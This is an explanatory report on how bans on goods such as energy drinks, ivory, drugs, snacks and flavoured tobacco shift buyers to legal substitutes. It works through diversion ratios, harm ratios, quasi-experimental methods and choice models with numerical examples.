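# Do bans shift demand to legal substitutes? Evidence from wildlife, drugs, consumer products and frontier AI

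## What substitution after a ban is and how it is measured

When a government, shop or company withdraws a product, some of its users give it up and others find a replacement. Economists call this switch to a replacement substitution or displacement. If the replacement is about as harmful as the original, the ban does less good than the fall in sales suggests. Substitution can follow any restriction on something people want, such as a wild animal, a painkiller, a flavoured cigarette or access to one of the most capable AI models. The question is how many former buyers move to something similar that is still legal, and whether that cancels the benefit of the ban.

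Suppose a school canteen sells 100 energy drinks a week until the head teacher bans them. Some students then go without. Some buy cans from a classmate who sells them against the rules. Some switch to iced coffee, which the canteen still sells and which also keeps them awake. Others buy energy drinks at the corner shop, or had stocked up in the week before the ban.

A buyer facing a ban can stop buying the good, buy it illegally, buy a legal near-substitute (a good that serves much the same purpose and stays legal or less controlled), or buy the same good elsewhere or before the ban takes effect. This report is about buyers who choose a legal near-substitute, like the students who turn to iced coffee. The other responses matter because nobody can tell whether a ban did any good without a rough count of them too.

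Retail researchers have studied a milder version of this, the stockout, since the 1960s. *Costumer reactions to real out-of-stocks* (Helm and Hegenbart, 2011) collects the results of earlier studies. In the one meta-analysis it includes, by Gruen, Corsten and Bharadwaj, 19 per cent of shoppers took a different pack of the same brand, 26 per cent took another brand, 31 per cent went to another store, 15 per cent waited and 9 per cent dropped the purchase. Across the studies, the share who dropped it ranged from 2 per cent for margarine to almost 19 per cent in a 1979 grocery study. Stockouts are a poor model of a ban, though, because 46 per cent of shoppers in the meta-analysis went to another store or waited, and a permanent ban that covers every shop rules out both. The figures can't show what those shoppers would have done instead.

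### The net-harm test

The diversion ratio, d, is the share of the restricted good's lost sales that goes to one given alternative. If the canteen loses 100 sales of energy drinks and sells 45 more iced coffees as a result, d for iced coffee is 0.45. The term comes from competition economics, where authorities use it to judge whether two merging firms sell close substitutes. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) defines it as the number of buyers who switch to the alternative divided by the number who leave the original product. The harm ratio, h, is the harm from one unit of the alternative divided by the harm from one unit of the restricted good. If caffeine is the concern and an iced coffee contains half as much as a can of energy drink, h is 0.5.

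Multiply d by h for every destination, the illegal market included, and add up the results. The ban lowers total harm only if

d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + d₃h₃ + … < 1

Each lost sale of the banned product removes one unit of harm, and the sum is the harm that substitutes add back per lost sale.

Suppose 45 of the 100 lost sales go to iced coffee, 15 go to the classmate with the rucksack, and 40 disappear because students stop. The classmate's cans are an extra-strong brand, so their h is 1.5. In the last column, a legal caffeine shot twice as strong as the banned drink replaces the iced coffee.

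| Where the 100 lost sales go | d | h | d × h | d × h with the caffeine shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal substitute | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.900 |
| Illegal market | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.45 | 1.125 |

With iced coffee as the substitute, the ban removes 55 per cent of the harm. With the caffeine shot, students take in an eighth more caffeine than before the ban, even though total purchases fall by 40 per cent. The ban breaks even when the legal substitute's harm ratio is about 1.72, or (1 − 0.225) / 0.45.

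The table has no row for the corner shop. If half of the 40 sales that seemed to vanish actually moved there, they would add 0.20, because the can is the same and its h is 1, and the sum would rise from 0.45 to 0.65. This problem is general, because "Stopped" is usually whatever remains after researchers have counted everything else. Any harmful destination their data miss ends up in that row and makes the ban look better. Leaving out the rucksack, for example, would lower the sum from 0.45 to 0.225. Stockpiles also distort the estimate, because a student who drinks from a full locker has not cut down, and for some weeks the drop in sales overstates the drop in consumption.

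The harm ratio is often the less certain of the two numbers, and it depends on which harm is considered. If an iced coffee has half the caffeine but more sugar, the ban passes the test for sleep but could fail it for dental health.

A legal substitute can also attract people who never used the restricted good. Tobacco researchers have calculated how many such newcomers would cancel the benefit of one smoker switching. If x is the harm of the substitute relative to smoking, a smoker who switches avoids 1 − x and each newcomer adds x, so (1 − x)/x newcomers cancel one switcher. *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers than switching* gives 99 newcomers at a relative harm of 1 per cent and 19 at 5 per cent. That paper argues for low-risk nicotine products and favours the 1 per cent figure, but the formula holds for any x. *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and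 Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society* cites a modelling estimate that 14 to 25 ex-smokers would have to take up snus, a moist oral tobacco, to offset one smoker who switched to it. By the same formula, that corresponds to an x of roughly 0.04 to 0.07. The number of newcomers needed falls quickly as x grows, and at 0.5, the value in the iced coffee example, one newcomer cancels one switcher.

The value of d can also depend on whether a product becomes more expensive or is removed. If the price of a can rises by 20 pence, the students who stop buying it are the ones who care most about 20 pence. If the can is removed, even its most devoted buyers have to stop, and the two groups may well make different choices next. Conlon and Mortimer show that a price rise yields the average diversion ratio among the people who leave because of it, while a removal yields the average among all former buyers.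 In a well-known set of car-market data, diversion to the outside option (here, buying no car) is about 30 per cent lower when measured by removal than by small price changes. Because a ban is a removal, a forecast for that market based on price data alone would overestimate how many people would stop buying cars.

The same distinction arises in retail mergers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority wants to know how customers would respond to higher prices, but Conlon and Mortimer note that it has trouble finding enough people who would leave over a price rise, so it asks what customers would do if the store closed. That question is a proxy in a merger review, but it is the right one for a ban, which also takes an option away.

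### Leakage, spillover and the balloon effect

In climate policy, the same problem is called leakage. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the rise in CO2 emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the cut inside them. This is the net-harm sum with every h set to 1, since a tonne of CO2 does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Some leakage occurs because fuel gets more expensive at home and production moves abroad. But lower demand at home can also push down the world price of fuel, so countries without restrictions burn more of it. In that case nobody has switched to a substitute, so a survey of former buyers would miss the effect.

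Spillover is a looser term. The IPCC uses it for the effects of one group of countries' measures on other countries, and treats leakage as one aspect of it. Statisticians use it more narrowly, for a policy's effect on a comparison group that researchers assumed was unaffected.

In drug policy, the "balloon effect" means that suppressing the trade in one place increases it in another. UNODC's *Making drug control 'fit for purpose'* (2008), a report by the head of the UN drugs office, uses the term only for this geographic shift. It treats "substance displacement", in which suppliers and users move to a drug with similar effects and looser controls, as a separate consequence of drug control. But AEA's *The heroin balloon* (2018), an American Economic Association article about people who moved from the painkiller OxyContin to heroin, uses the term for a change of substance.

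The balloon image also implies that nobody ever stops, because a squeezed balloon keeps all its air. UNODC adds that an overall reduction may well accompany the increase elsewhere. The agency has a stake in the control system it describes, so its statement isn't proof of a reduction, but the logic is sound, because an increase elsewhere is compatible with a sum of 0.1 or 1.3.

The intergovernmental biodiversity panel's glossary entry (IPBES's *leakage effect*) describes a reduction "relative to a baseline" that an increase elsewhere partly offsets. In practice, most of the difficulty is in establishing the baseline.

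### Why rising sales of a substitute prove little

If the canteen sold 5 iced coffees a week before the ban and 50 after it, sales rose by 900 per cent. The rise would be only 10 per cent if it had sold 450 before and 495 after, although the canteen sells 45 more coffees a week in both cases. A percentage rise from a small base is therefore almost no guide to how much of the lost trade moved to the substitute.

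The cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in demand for one good when the price of another rises by one per cent. Conlon and Mortimer also point out that a substitute with a higher elasticity can gain fewer customers if its market share is smaller. For example, a substitute with 10 per cent of the market and an elasticity of 0.03 gains fewer customers than one with 35 per cent of the market and an elasticity of 0.01.

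An existing trend can also be mistaken for substitution. Suppose weekly sales of iced coffee were 60 just before the ban and had been rising by 15 each month. If they reach 105 three months later, the trend alone would explain the increase, and the ban may have had no effect.

Something else may also have affected sales of both products. Exam season, for example, raises demand for anything with caffeine. The cause of the ban can also cause the switch. If a student collapsed after four cans, the head teacher might have banned the drink in the same week that half the school went off it, and some students would have turned to coffee without a ban. Flat sales don't prove that there was no substitution, either. In a cold term, iced coffee sales might have fallen if the ban hadn't led some students to switch.

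Researchers need to know the difference between sales under the ban and what sales would have been in the same weeks without it. They can't observe the latter, so they have to estimate it.

### Difference-in-differences

The most common way to estimate what would have happened without the ban is to compare the school with a second one that kept its energy drinks. If iced coffee sales rose from 60 to 105 at the school with the ban and from 50 to 80 at the other, the estimated effect is 45 − 30 = 15 coffees, and d drops from 0.45 to 0.15. This assumes that the figure of 100 lost cans is right, which takes the same kind of comparison to establish. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the 1840s and sets out its assumptions. Without the ban, average sales at both schools would have changed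 by the same amount (the "parallel trends" assumption), nobody reacts to the ban before it starts, and the ban at one school doesn't affect sales at the other.

Bans tend to violate the last two assumptions. Students who hear of the ban in advance stock up, which inflates sales before it starts. Baker and colleagues point out that when an announcement changes behaviour, the ban effectively starts at the announcement. And if students go to the other school's canteen for energy drinks, its sales rise and the estimated loss is too large.

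Parallel trends are hard to check. Researchers usually show that the two groups moved together before the policy, but trends can be parallel before a policy and diverge after it for unrelated reasons, as *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) stresses. The result can also depend on the scale used. Suppose the comparison school were bigger, and iced coffee there rose from 200 to 260 cups. At the school with the ban, iced coffee rose by 45 cups, 15 fewer than at the comparison school, so the ban seems to have reduced it. In percentages, iced coffee rose by 75 per cent at the school with the ban and by 30 per cent at the comparison school, so the ban seems to have increased it. According to *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025), trends that are parallel on one scale typically aren't parallel on another, and in most applications the estimate changes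 with the scale.

A more technical problem arises when many places adopt a ban at different dates. The regression that economists long used for such data can give some of the affected places a negative weight in the average, so the result could be negative even if every effect was positive. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, checked how often this happens by re-running 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers with newer methods. The sign changed in 12 to 15 per cent of comparisons, often because of noise. Hull estimates a 0.7 to 2.4 per cent chance that the old regression gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign. This problem alone is therefore not a reason to dismiss older studies of bans. But Hull's comparison does not test the assumption of parallel trends, which the newer methods also need.

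### Synthetic controls

Sometimes no single school is a good match. Researchers can then blend several, say half of one, 30 per cent of another and 20 per cent of a third, choosing the weights so that the blend's past sales track those of the school with the ban. The gap that opens between the two after the ban is the estimated effect. The blend is called a synthetic control, and the schools that go into it are the donor pool. This method suits bans in one country or state, where there is only one case to study. *A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference* (2024) explains that the blend may mislead if the ban also affects the donors. Excluding such donors normally takes detailed local knowledge, so *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) offers a statistical screen for them. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods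 with Spillover Effects* (Cao and Dowd, 2019) re-examined a classic application of the method, California's tobacco control programme, and found evidence of spillovers. The neighbours that most resemble a place, and would otherwise make good donors, are often where its buyers go after a ban. If a donor picks up this displaced trade, the blend's sales of the restricted good are too high, and the ban appears to have reduced sales by more than it did.

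## What economic models predict

Economists model a ban in two main ways: as a price rise if people can still get the good illegally, or as the removal of one option from a list if nobody can get it. Either method yields a diversion ratio, but the ratio depends heavily on how similar the modeller assumes the products are.

### A ban as a price rise

A banned good costs more to supply. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, give the reasons: sellers pay to hide their trade, lose stock to the authorities and face penalties. If sellers compete, the price just covers these costs. With c as the legal cost of a unit, A the cost of hiding it, F the penalty per unit and θ the odds of capture, the price is

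P = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

Suppose the classmate who sells energy drinks against the rules buys each can for £1 and spends 50p on hiding it. Teachers find one can in five, so the odds of losing a can are 0.25 (one lost for every four sold), and fine the seller £2 for each one. The seller must charge about £2.38 a can to break even. Buyers also spend time looking for the seller and risk detention. Becker and colleagues add these burdens to the money price and call the total the full price.

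A higher full price sends some buyers to substitutes. Suppose a rise of 1 per cent cuts sales of energy drinks by 0.8 per cent (an own-price elasticity of −0.8) and raises sales of iced coffee by 0.4 per cent (a cross-price elasticity of 0.4). If students buy 100 cans and 60 coffees a week, a rise of 10 per cent means 8 fewer cans and 2.4 more coffees, so the diversion ratio is 0.3. Conlon and Mortimer give the general formula, which ignores the minus sign of the own-price elasticity:

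d = (cross-price elasticity ÷ own-price elasticity) × (sales of the substitute ÷ sales of the restricted good)

A cross-price elasticity can also be negative. If students buy crisps only to go with an energy drink, a ban on the drink reduces crisp sales too.

Elasticities describe small price changes, and a ban usually causes a large one. If the price rises from £1 to £2.38, or about 138 per cent, multiplying by an elasticity of −0.8 gives a 110 per cent fall in sales, which is impossible. If the elasticity stays at −0.8 at every price, sales halve. They never reach zero, however high the price, so this kind of demand curve can't represent a complete removal. A straight-line demand curve does reach zero, and its diversion ratio is the same at every price. Conlon and Mortimer find that the ratio is constant in only two standard models, straight-line demand and the plain logit. In other models,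 a ratio estimated from a small price rise need not hold for a ban.

### A ban as the removal of an option

The logit is the simplest widely used model of choice between products. Each option has an appeal common to all buyers, plus a random element that differs from buyer to buyer, and everyone picks the option with the highest total. If Vₖ is the common appeal of option k, its share of choices is e^Vₖ divided by the sum of the same term over all options. Removing one option shrinks the sum and leaves the other terms alone, so every remaining share grows by the same proportion. The diversion ratio from A to k is therefore

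d = sₖ / (1 − s_A)

where s is a share before the ban. Suppose product A has 40 per cent of choices, B has 30 and C has 10, while 20 per cent of people buy none of them. A ban on A sends 30/60, or 50 per cent, of its buyers to B, 16.7 per cent to C and 33.3 per cent to nothing.

The plain logit model needs only market shares to make a forecast, but it fails when a remaining option closely resembles the banned one. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* uses the standard example, in which half of all travellers drive and half take the bus. If some buses are now red and others blue, the model treats the colours as separate options and predicts that only a third of travellers will drive. If red buses are then banned, it predicts that half of their passengers will switch to cars, even though blue buses stop at the same places. Real forecasts can go wrong in the same way. TFResource's *Chapter 8 Nested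 Logit Model* gives the example of a new light rail line, which should draw most of its passengers from buses and car pools, whereas the plain logit predicts that it will draw them from every mode in proportion to its share.

Modellers correct this by grouping similar options in a "nest". A parameter σ, between 0 and 1, sets how far a buyer's liking for one option in the nest extends to the others. At 0 the model is the plain logit. At 1, buyers who lose one option all switch to another in the same nest, as long as one remains.

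If A and C are in the same nest and together have 50 per cent of choices, with C accounting for a fifth of that, removing A reduces the nest's attractiveness to 0.2^(1−σ) of its previous level. When σ is 0.5, that is 0.447, so C's new share is 0.447 × 50 / (0.447 × 50 + 50), or 30.9 per cent. C gains 20.9 of A's 40 percentage points, a diversion ratio of 52 per cent. The table compares this result with those for other values of σ and for a small price rise instead of a ban.

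| Model and event | To C (%) | To B (%) | To nothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit, ban or price rise | 16.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Nested, σ = 0.5, small price rise | 37.5 | 37.5 | 25.0 |
| Nested, σ = 0.5, ban | 52.3 | 28.6 | 19.1 |
| Nested, σ = 0.8, small price rise | 64.3 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Nested, σ = 0.8, ban | 80.1 | 12.0 | 8.0 |

The choice of model can decide whether a ban looks worthwhile. Suppose C is as harmful as A, and B is harmless. For the same market shares before the ban, the plain logit implies that the ban removes 83 per cent of the harm, while the model with σ at 0.8 implies that it removes 20 per cent.

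In this example, a ban on A also diverts more people to its twin, C, than a price rise does, because A's most devoted buyers tend to like the features A shares with C.

Modellers can't work out σ or the right nests from market shares alone. They have to estimate σ from how people actually switch, or borrow it from a similar market. A crude nest improves some predictions but not others. In the car data that Conlon and Mortimer use, the plain logit predicts that 89 per cent of buyers who lose their chosen car would buy no car. A richer model, the random-coefficients logit, puts the figure at about 20 per cent for small price rises. Putting every car in one nest also brings the figure down to about 20 per cent. But it underestimates diversion to each car's closest rival, at roughly 4 per cent instead of 5, because it treats a Toyota Camry as no more like a Honda Accord than like a Cadillac.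 The random-coefficients logit lets tastes differ between buyers, so people who are likely to choose an Accord are also likely to choose a Camry.

Another weak point is the 20 per cent who buy nothing, because that figure depends on whom the modeller counts as a potential buyer. Suppose the modeller adds 80 people for every 100 in the example, all of whom could have bought one of the products but never do. The shares of A, B and C shrink, and the plain logit's diversion to nothing rises from 33 to 71 per cent, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Richer models have the same problem. When Conlon and Mortimer tripled the number of servings that people could have bought in a simulated cereal market, estimated diversion to nothing rose from 33 to 78 per cent. A forecast that most buyers will stop buying therefore deserves suspicion until the modeller has explained who counts as a potential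 buyer.

### When enforcement is worth its cost

Becker and colleagues use the price-rise approach to ask whether a government should enforce a ban at all. Their answer depends on the own-price elasticity of demand. Suppose enforcement raises the price of a drug by 10 per cent. With an elasticity of −0.5, consumption falls by 5 per cent, but users spend about 5 per cent more because the higher price outweighs the smaller quantity. Since sellers' revenue just covers their costs, the extra money pays for more smuggling, concealment and replacement of seized stock, so the drug trade uses more resources even though drug use falls. With an elasticity of −1.5, consumption falls by 15 per cent and total spending falls by about 5 per cent.

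The government in their model compares this cost with the harm it prevents. The social value of one more unit is what the user would pay for it, P, minus the harm it does to others. Enforcement is worthwhile only if that value is lower than marginal revenue, the change in total spending when consumption rises by one unit. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, marginal revenue is P(1 + 1/ε). At an elasticity of −0.5, marginal revenue is −P, so the harm must be more than twice the price. At an elasticity of −1.5, it is P/3, so the harm need only exceed two-thirds of the price. These thresholds assume that police work costs nothing, so the true ones are higher.

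Becker and colleagues put the central estimate of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs at about −0.5, but they warn that no reliable estimates exist because data on illegal prices and quantities are scarce. They also caution that users of addictive goods respond more to price changes in the long run than in the short run.

Their model contains no legal substitute, so it leaves out the harm that displaced buyers do. But substitutes largely determine the elasticity. When a good has a close legal substitute, a small price rise makes buyers switch, so demand is elastic and enforcement looks cheap and effective, but displacement is also likely to be largest. The net-harm sum corrects for this displacement. With the iced coffee example's sum of 0.45 and an elasticity of −0.5, the harm per unit must exceed 3.6 times the price instead of twice the price, assuming that the substitutes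 sell at cost.

Becker and colleagues prefer a tax on a legal product. Like a ban, a tax raises the price, but the money goes to the government instead of paying for concealment. They show that the best tax can cut consumption by more than the best enforcement of a ban. This result assumes that legal status doesn't itself change how many people want the good. They say the evidence on that assumption is unclear, and conservationists who oppose legal wildlife sales think it is wrong.

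### How a legal substitute changes the illegal market

A legal substitute may shrink the illegal market. After the 1989 ban on international trade in elephant ivory, Russian suppliers began selling the tusks of extinct mammoths, which the ban did not cover. In Farah and Boyce's model (*Elephants and mammoths*, 2019), this competition lowers the price of elephant ivory and therefore the reward for killing an elephant. They estimate that the price would have doubled without Russia's exports in 2010–2012.

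How far poaching falls depends on the poachers' costs. Suppose mammoth ivory takes a fifth of the demand for elephant ivory. If poachers can supply any amount at the same cost per tusk, poaching falls by a fifth. But if their supply elasticity is 0.5 and the demand elasticity is −0.5, the price drops by about 20 per cent, some buyers return because ivory is cheaper, and poaching falls by only about 10 per cent.

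In *The Complex Interaction of Markets For Endangered Species Products* (2003), the economist Carolyn Fischer studies why legal sales might fail to have this effect, or have the opposite one. She models certified ivory, such as tusks from elephants that died naturally. It is the same material as poached ivory, but the reasoning also applies to a look-alike. She assumes two kinds of buyer. Law-abiding buyers accept only certified ivory, and the others buy whichever ivory is cheaper.

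Suppose a government sells 100 tonnes of certified ivory. If law-abiding buyers want 60 tonnes at the black-market price, the other 40 go to people who would otherwise have bought poached ivory, and poaching becomes less profitable. If law-abiding buyers want 150 tonnes at that price, they outbid everyone else, the certified price rises above the black-market price, and the illegal trade continues as before. The sales don't encourage poaching in either case, but this result holds only if the two markets stay separate and the sales don't change illegal buyers' tastes or illegal sellers' costs.

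Some people are ashamed to own ivory because most of it comes from poachers, but a large legal trade makes ownership look respectable. In Resources' *Can market incentives from limited, legalized trade in certain products help protect endangered species?*, Fischer explains that this raises what law-abiding buyers will pay. They then buy certified ivory that might have gone to black-market customers, so legal sales reduce poaching less, but poaching still doesn't rise while the markets are separate. She expects stigma to matter more for goods that people display, such as ivory, than for goods they consume, such as medicinal rhino horn. For ivory, a limited sale may therefore work better than a large one, because it supplies some illegal buyers without making ownership respectable.

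The danger is greater if stigma also deters people from buying the banned good itself. Smithsonian Magazine's *Appalled by the Illegal Trade in Elephant Ivory, a Biologist Decided to Make His Own* (2017) reports Fischer's view that the effect of synthetic ivory depends on whether the fall in price from plentiful substitutes outweighs the rise in demand from fading stigma.

Laundering connects the two markets. When certified ivory costs more than poached ivory, smugglers can gain by selling poached tusks as certified ones, as long as the price gap exceeds the cost of passing them off. This moves illegal stock into the legal market, which raises black-market prices and gives poachers part of the gain. Fading stigma makes certified ivory more expensive and widens the price gap, so the two effects are worse together than apart. Fischer concludes that a complete ban may give poachers the weakest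 incentive when law-abiding demand is high. In Japan, smuggled ivory sold for less than half the legal price after the ban. This fits her account of separate markets, though she cautions that five dealers dominated the legal trade and may have distorted its prices.

How easily sellers can pass off banned goods as legal ones depends on paperwork as much as on appearance. RUSI's *Stolen Species, Missed Opportunities* attributes laundering in Latin America's wildlife trade to permits that are hard to verify, poor tracing of animals and unclear rules. Laundering is much harder when inspectors can tell the legal substitute from the banned good at a glance.

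A legal trade may also make ordinary smuggling cheaper, because inspectors can no longer treat every tusk as suspect. Fischer points out that this need not increase poaching if the main effect is fewer seizures. Traders who want to deliver 100 tusks need 125 if inspectors seize a fifth and 200 if inspectors seize half, so more seizures can lead to more elephants being killed when buyers are insensitive to price. The risk of more poaching is clearer when a legal trade makes it cheaper to poach or launder tusks.

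These effects can work in opposite directions within one market. Suppose people buy 1,000 units of a banned good illegally. A legal substitute attracts 200 of those sales, while weaker stigma creates 120 new ones, leaving 920. Illegal sellers can also hide behind the legal trade, which cuts their costs by 20 per cent. With an elasticity of −0.5, that raises illegal sales by about 10 per cent, to 1,012, slightly more than before the substitute was introduced. Without the cost saving, illegal sales would have fallen by 8 per cent. The substitute helps most when existing buyers of the banned good accept it, inspectors can recognise it and stigma was deterring few people from buying. Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, infer from poaching records around a legal ivory sale in 2008 that the harmful effects can outweigh the helpful ones.

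Some buyers fit none of these models. Higher prices reduce demand for most goods, but *How illegal wildlife trade adheres to and defies conventional market behavior* (Midgette and Gore, 2026) argues that scarcity can make certain wildlife products more desirable as status symbols. In Maryland Today's *Study challenges one size fits all policies for illegal wildlife trade*, Midgette describes these buyers as a small group drawn by rarity and illegality, and still expects restrictions to shrink most markets. But a plentiful legal substitute would do little to satisfy buyers who want the product because it is rare.

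### Whether anyone can supply the substitute

The diversion formulas assume that producers of the substitute can meet all demand at the current price. If the canteen's coffee machine makes only 60 cups a week and already sells them all, a ban on energy drinks can't raise coffee sales. Former energy-drink buyers either go without or buy cups that regular coffee drinkers would have bought, and those coffee drinkers must then find something else. A survey asking students what they would switch to would miss this capacity limit and overestimate displacement.

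The supply of most substitutes is neither fixed nor unlimited. Suppose a ban would raise demand for a substitute by 10 per cent at its present price. If the supply elasticity is 1 and the demand elasticity is −1, the price rises by about 5 per cent, so sales grow by only about 5 per cent. Becker and colleagues find a similar effect in the banned good's own market, where a given burden on the trade reduces consumption by less when supply is inelastic. Midgette and Gore stress that wild animals and plants have biological limits that no technology can overcome. If the substitute for a banned species is another wild species, its price may climb quickly while hunters deplete it, and each extra unit taken then does more harm than the one before.

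Over a longer period, a ban can lead firms to develop new substitutes, especially close imitations of the banned product. Suppose that C, the close twin of A, has not yet been invented. Developing it would cost £400,000, and each percentage point of the market is worth £10,000 in profit. While A is on sale, C would win 10 per cent of the market and earn £100,000, so nobody develops it. With σ at 0.8, a ban on A raises C's potential share to 42 per cent and its profit to £420,000, which is enough to cover the development cost. If C were no closer to A than to anything else, as in the plain logit, its share would reach only 16.7 per cent and nobody would develop it.

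Mammoth ivory is an example of induced supply, since Farah and Boyce describe its production as a response to the elephant ivory ban. A diversion ratio estimated from the products on sale before a ban can't include a product developed because of the ban, and a study done soon afterwards may miss it too. The new product need not be harmful. Making synthetic ivory kills no elephants, so its harm ratio is close to zero unless it provides cover for selling real ivory. The incentive to develop a substitute also depends on what developers expect regulators to do next. If they expect a ban on C within a year, they will count on only one year's profit and may decide C isn't worth inventing.

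## Experiments and surveys that take a product away

The most direct way to find out how similar two products seem to buyers is to take one off sale and record what people buy instead. Researchers can do this with real goods, or they can ask people what they would choose from a hypothetical menu. A survey is cheaper and can include products that are illegal to sell, but respondents don't face the consequences of their choices.

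### Empty columns in vending machines

In 2007 and 2008, a Chicago vending company removed best-selling snacks from 60 machines in office buildings for an experiment. Conlon and Mortimer (2010), in *Effects of Product Availability*, report eight removals, each lasting two and a half to three weeks. Six involved a single product: Snickers, Peanut M&Ms, animal crackers, chocolate chip cookies, Doritos or Cheetos. The other two involved pairs: Snickers with Peanut M&Ms, and Doritos with Cheetos. A card in the empty column marked the product as temporarily unavailable.

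The company emptied the column in every machine at a site, because customers might otherwise have gone from floor to floor looking for a Snickers. This left no machine in the building for comparison, so Conlon and Mortimer used other weeks at the same site. They chose weeks with similar sales of products they didn't expect to be substitutes, which for Snickers were mostly crisps and pretzels. They say the experiments are not randomised trials, because they chose the comparison weeks afterwards from ordinary sales records.

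In the comparison weeks, the machines sold about 323 Snickers a week. When Snickers were removed, weekly sales of Peanut M&Ms rose by 118 and those of Twix by 110. If all Snickers buyers had switched to other snacks in proportion to those snacks' existing sales, as the plain logit model assumes, weekly sales would have risen by about 21 for Peanut M&Ms and 11 for Twix.

These raw gains are too large to come from substitution alone, however. The five products that gained most sold 370 more units between them, which is more than the drop in Snickers sales. Demand must have been higher during the removal for some other reason, and the comparison weeks didn't fully correct for it. When Peanut M&Ms were removed, total sales even rose by 54 a week.

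Conlon and Mortimer tried to reduce this noise in a later analysis of four of the removals, covering 66 machines. They first chose comparison weeks by total sales and calculated each diversion ratio separately. The positive ratios for Snickers added up to about 300 per cent and the negative ones to about −240 per cent. Some ratios came from tiny samples, such as one group of sweets that seemed to capture 90 per cent of lost Snickers sales, based on nine extra packets. The researchers then ruled out negative ratios and required all the ratios for a removed product, including the one for buying nothing, to total 100 per cent. The ratio for those sweets fell to 0.7 per cent.

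| Product removed | Largest gains, after the adjustment (% of lost sales) | Bought nothing, before (%) | Bought nothing, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snickers | Peanut M&Ms 18.4, Twix 15.9 | 47.5 | 23.1 |
| Peanut M&Ms | Snickers 16.5, Twix 6.8 | 48.9 | 36.3 |
| Zoo Animal Crackers | Rold Gold pretzels 9.9, Snickers 7.6 | 49.8 | 22.0 |
| Famous Amos cookies | Sun Chips 15.7, Planters peanuts 8.8 | 48.3 | 21.0 |

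Even the adjusted figures are far from proportional. With 23 per cent of Snickers buyers buying nothing, proportional switching would send about 5 per cent to Peanut M&Ms and 3 per cent to Twix. The estimates are roughly three and a half times as high for Peanut M&Ms and five and a half times as high for Twix.

The pretzel result is less convincing. Average weekly sales of Rold Gold were 74 to 115 per cent above normal in all four removals, but one brand of pretzel seems unlikely to be a leading substitute for two chocolate products, a cracker and a cookie. Part of the rise could be due to restocking, because the vending company was replacing some of a rival's pretzels with other brands during these years, including some from PepsiCo, which owns Rold Gold.

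### How many buyers gave up

The experiment is much less informative about how many people bought nothing. Before the adjustment, all four estimates are just under 50 per cent, probably because of the method. Conlon and Mortimer compared each removal week only with weeks whose total sales were higher by between zero and the missing product's expected sales. If those weeks are spread evenly over that range, the average difference is half the missing product's sales, whatever its buyers did.

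The adjusted figures have a different weakness. The ratios cannot be negative and must add up to 100 per cent, so chance gains among some 65 products reduce the share left for "nothing". The true share for "nothing" could therefore be higher than the figure in the last column.

For Snickers, the simple comparison in the 2010 paper implies that only 3 per cent of lost sales were not replaced by sales of other products. Two demand models fitted to the same sales records give 23 and 49 per cent. The estimates differ because Snickers made up only 5.5 per cent of sales, while total sales at a site often changed by more than 20 per cent from week to week. Studies of real bans have the same problem whenever the banned product is a small part of a volatile market.

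The "nothing" category also includes customers who bought a Snickers elsewhere, like those who used the corner shop in the canteen example. Others may have waited, since the product would return, according to the card. Conlon and Mortimer saw little sign of such delayed effects but couldn't test for them directly.

The results of the double removals are too noisy to show whether more people stop buying when a ban also covers the closest substitute. Removing Snickers and Peanut M&Ms together reduced total sales by 37 per cent of the two products' usual sales, compared with 3 per cent for Snickers alone. But salty snacks showed the opposite pattern, with a reduction of 9 per cent when Doritos and Cheetos were both removed, and 36 and 45 per cent when they were removed separately.

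### Testing the models against the removals

Conlon and Mortimer also checked how well standard demand models could reproduce the results. Their random-coefficients model, based on tastes for fat, salt and sugar, predicted that Twix sales would be 9 per cent higher in the removal weeks than in the comparison weeks, but the actual difference was 58 per cent. For Peanut M&Ms, it predicted 10 per cent and the actual difference was 33 per cent. The nested logit model did about as badly. Some of the gap is noise in the sales data, but the researchers also suspect that the models left out features buyers care about, such as peanuts. Salted peanuts sold more when Snickers or Peanut M&Ms were removed, although they have little in common with either in fat, salt and sugar.

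A model that forecasts the effects of a ban from a list of product features will underestimate the shift to the closest substitute if the list omits the feature that made people choose the banned product. It will assign too many of that product's buyers to more distant alternatives.

The removals also improved the models. When the researchers refitted the nested logit without the experimental data, the σ for the confectionery nest fell from 0.43 to 0.34, which implies less switching between sweets. Outside the experiments, the best-selling chocolate bars were nearly always in stock together, so the records rarely showed what people bought when one was missing.

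Prices hardly changed during the trial, so it can't show what a price rise would do. This may matter little for identifying the closest substitute. In models that Conlon and Mortimer fitted to car data, removing a product and raising its price slightly led to the same closest substitute 97 per cent of the time, and in simulated cereal data they did so 90 per cent of the time. A larger limitation is that three weeks is too short for manufacturers to develop an imitation and leaves customers little time to form new habits. Office workers choosing a snack are also a poor guide to how people who are dependent on a drug would respond.

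### Choice experiments on flavour bans

Tobacco researchers use discrete-choice experiments because it would be difficult to withdraw a flavour from thousands of smokers for three weeks. Respondents see a series of menus of products with varying features and pick the option they would take from each. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature adds to a product's appeal.

*Should flavours be banned in cigarettes and e-cigarettes?* (Buckell, Marti and Sindelar, 2019) uses this method to predict the effects of several possible bans in the United States. The 2017 working paper, *Should Flavors be Banned in E-cigarettes?*, describes a nationally representative sample of 2,031 adult smokers and recent quitters. At the time, menthol was the only flavour still legal in American cigarettes, while e-cigarettes came in more than 7,000 flavours.

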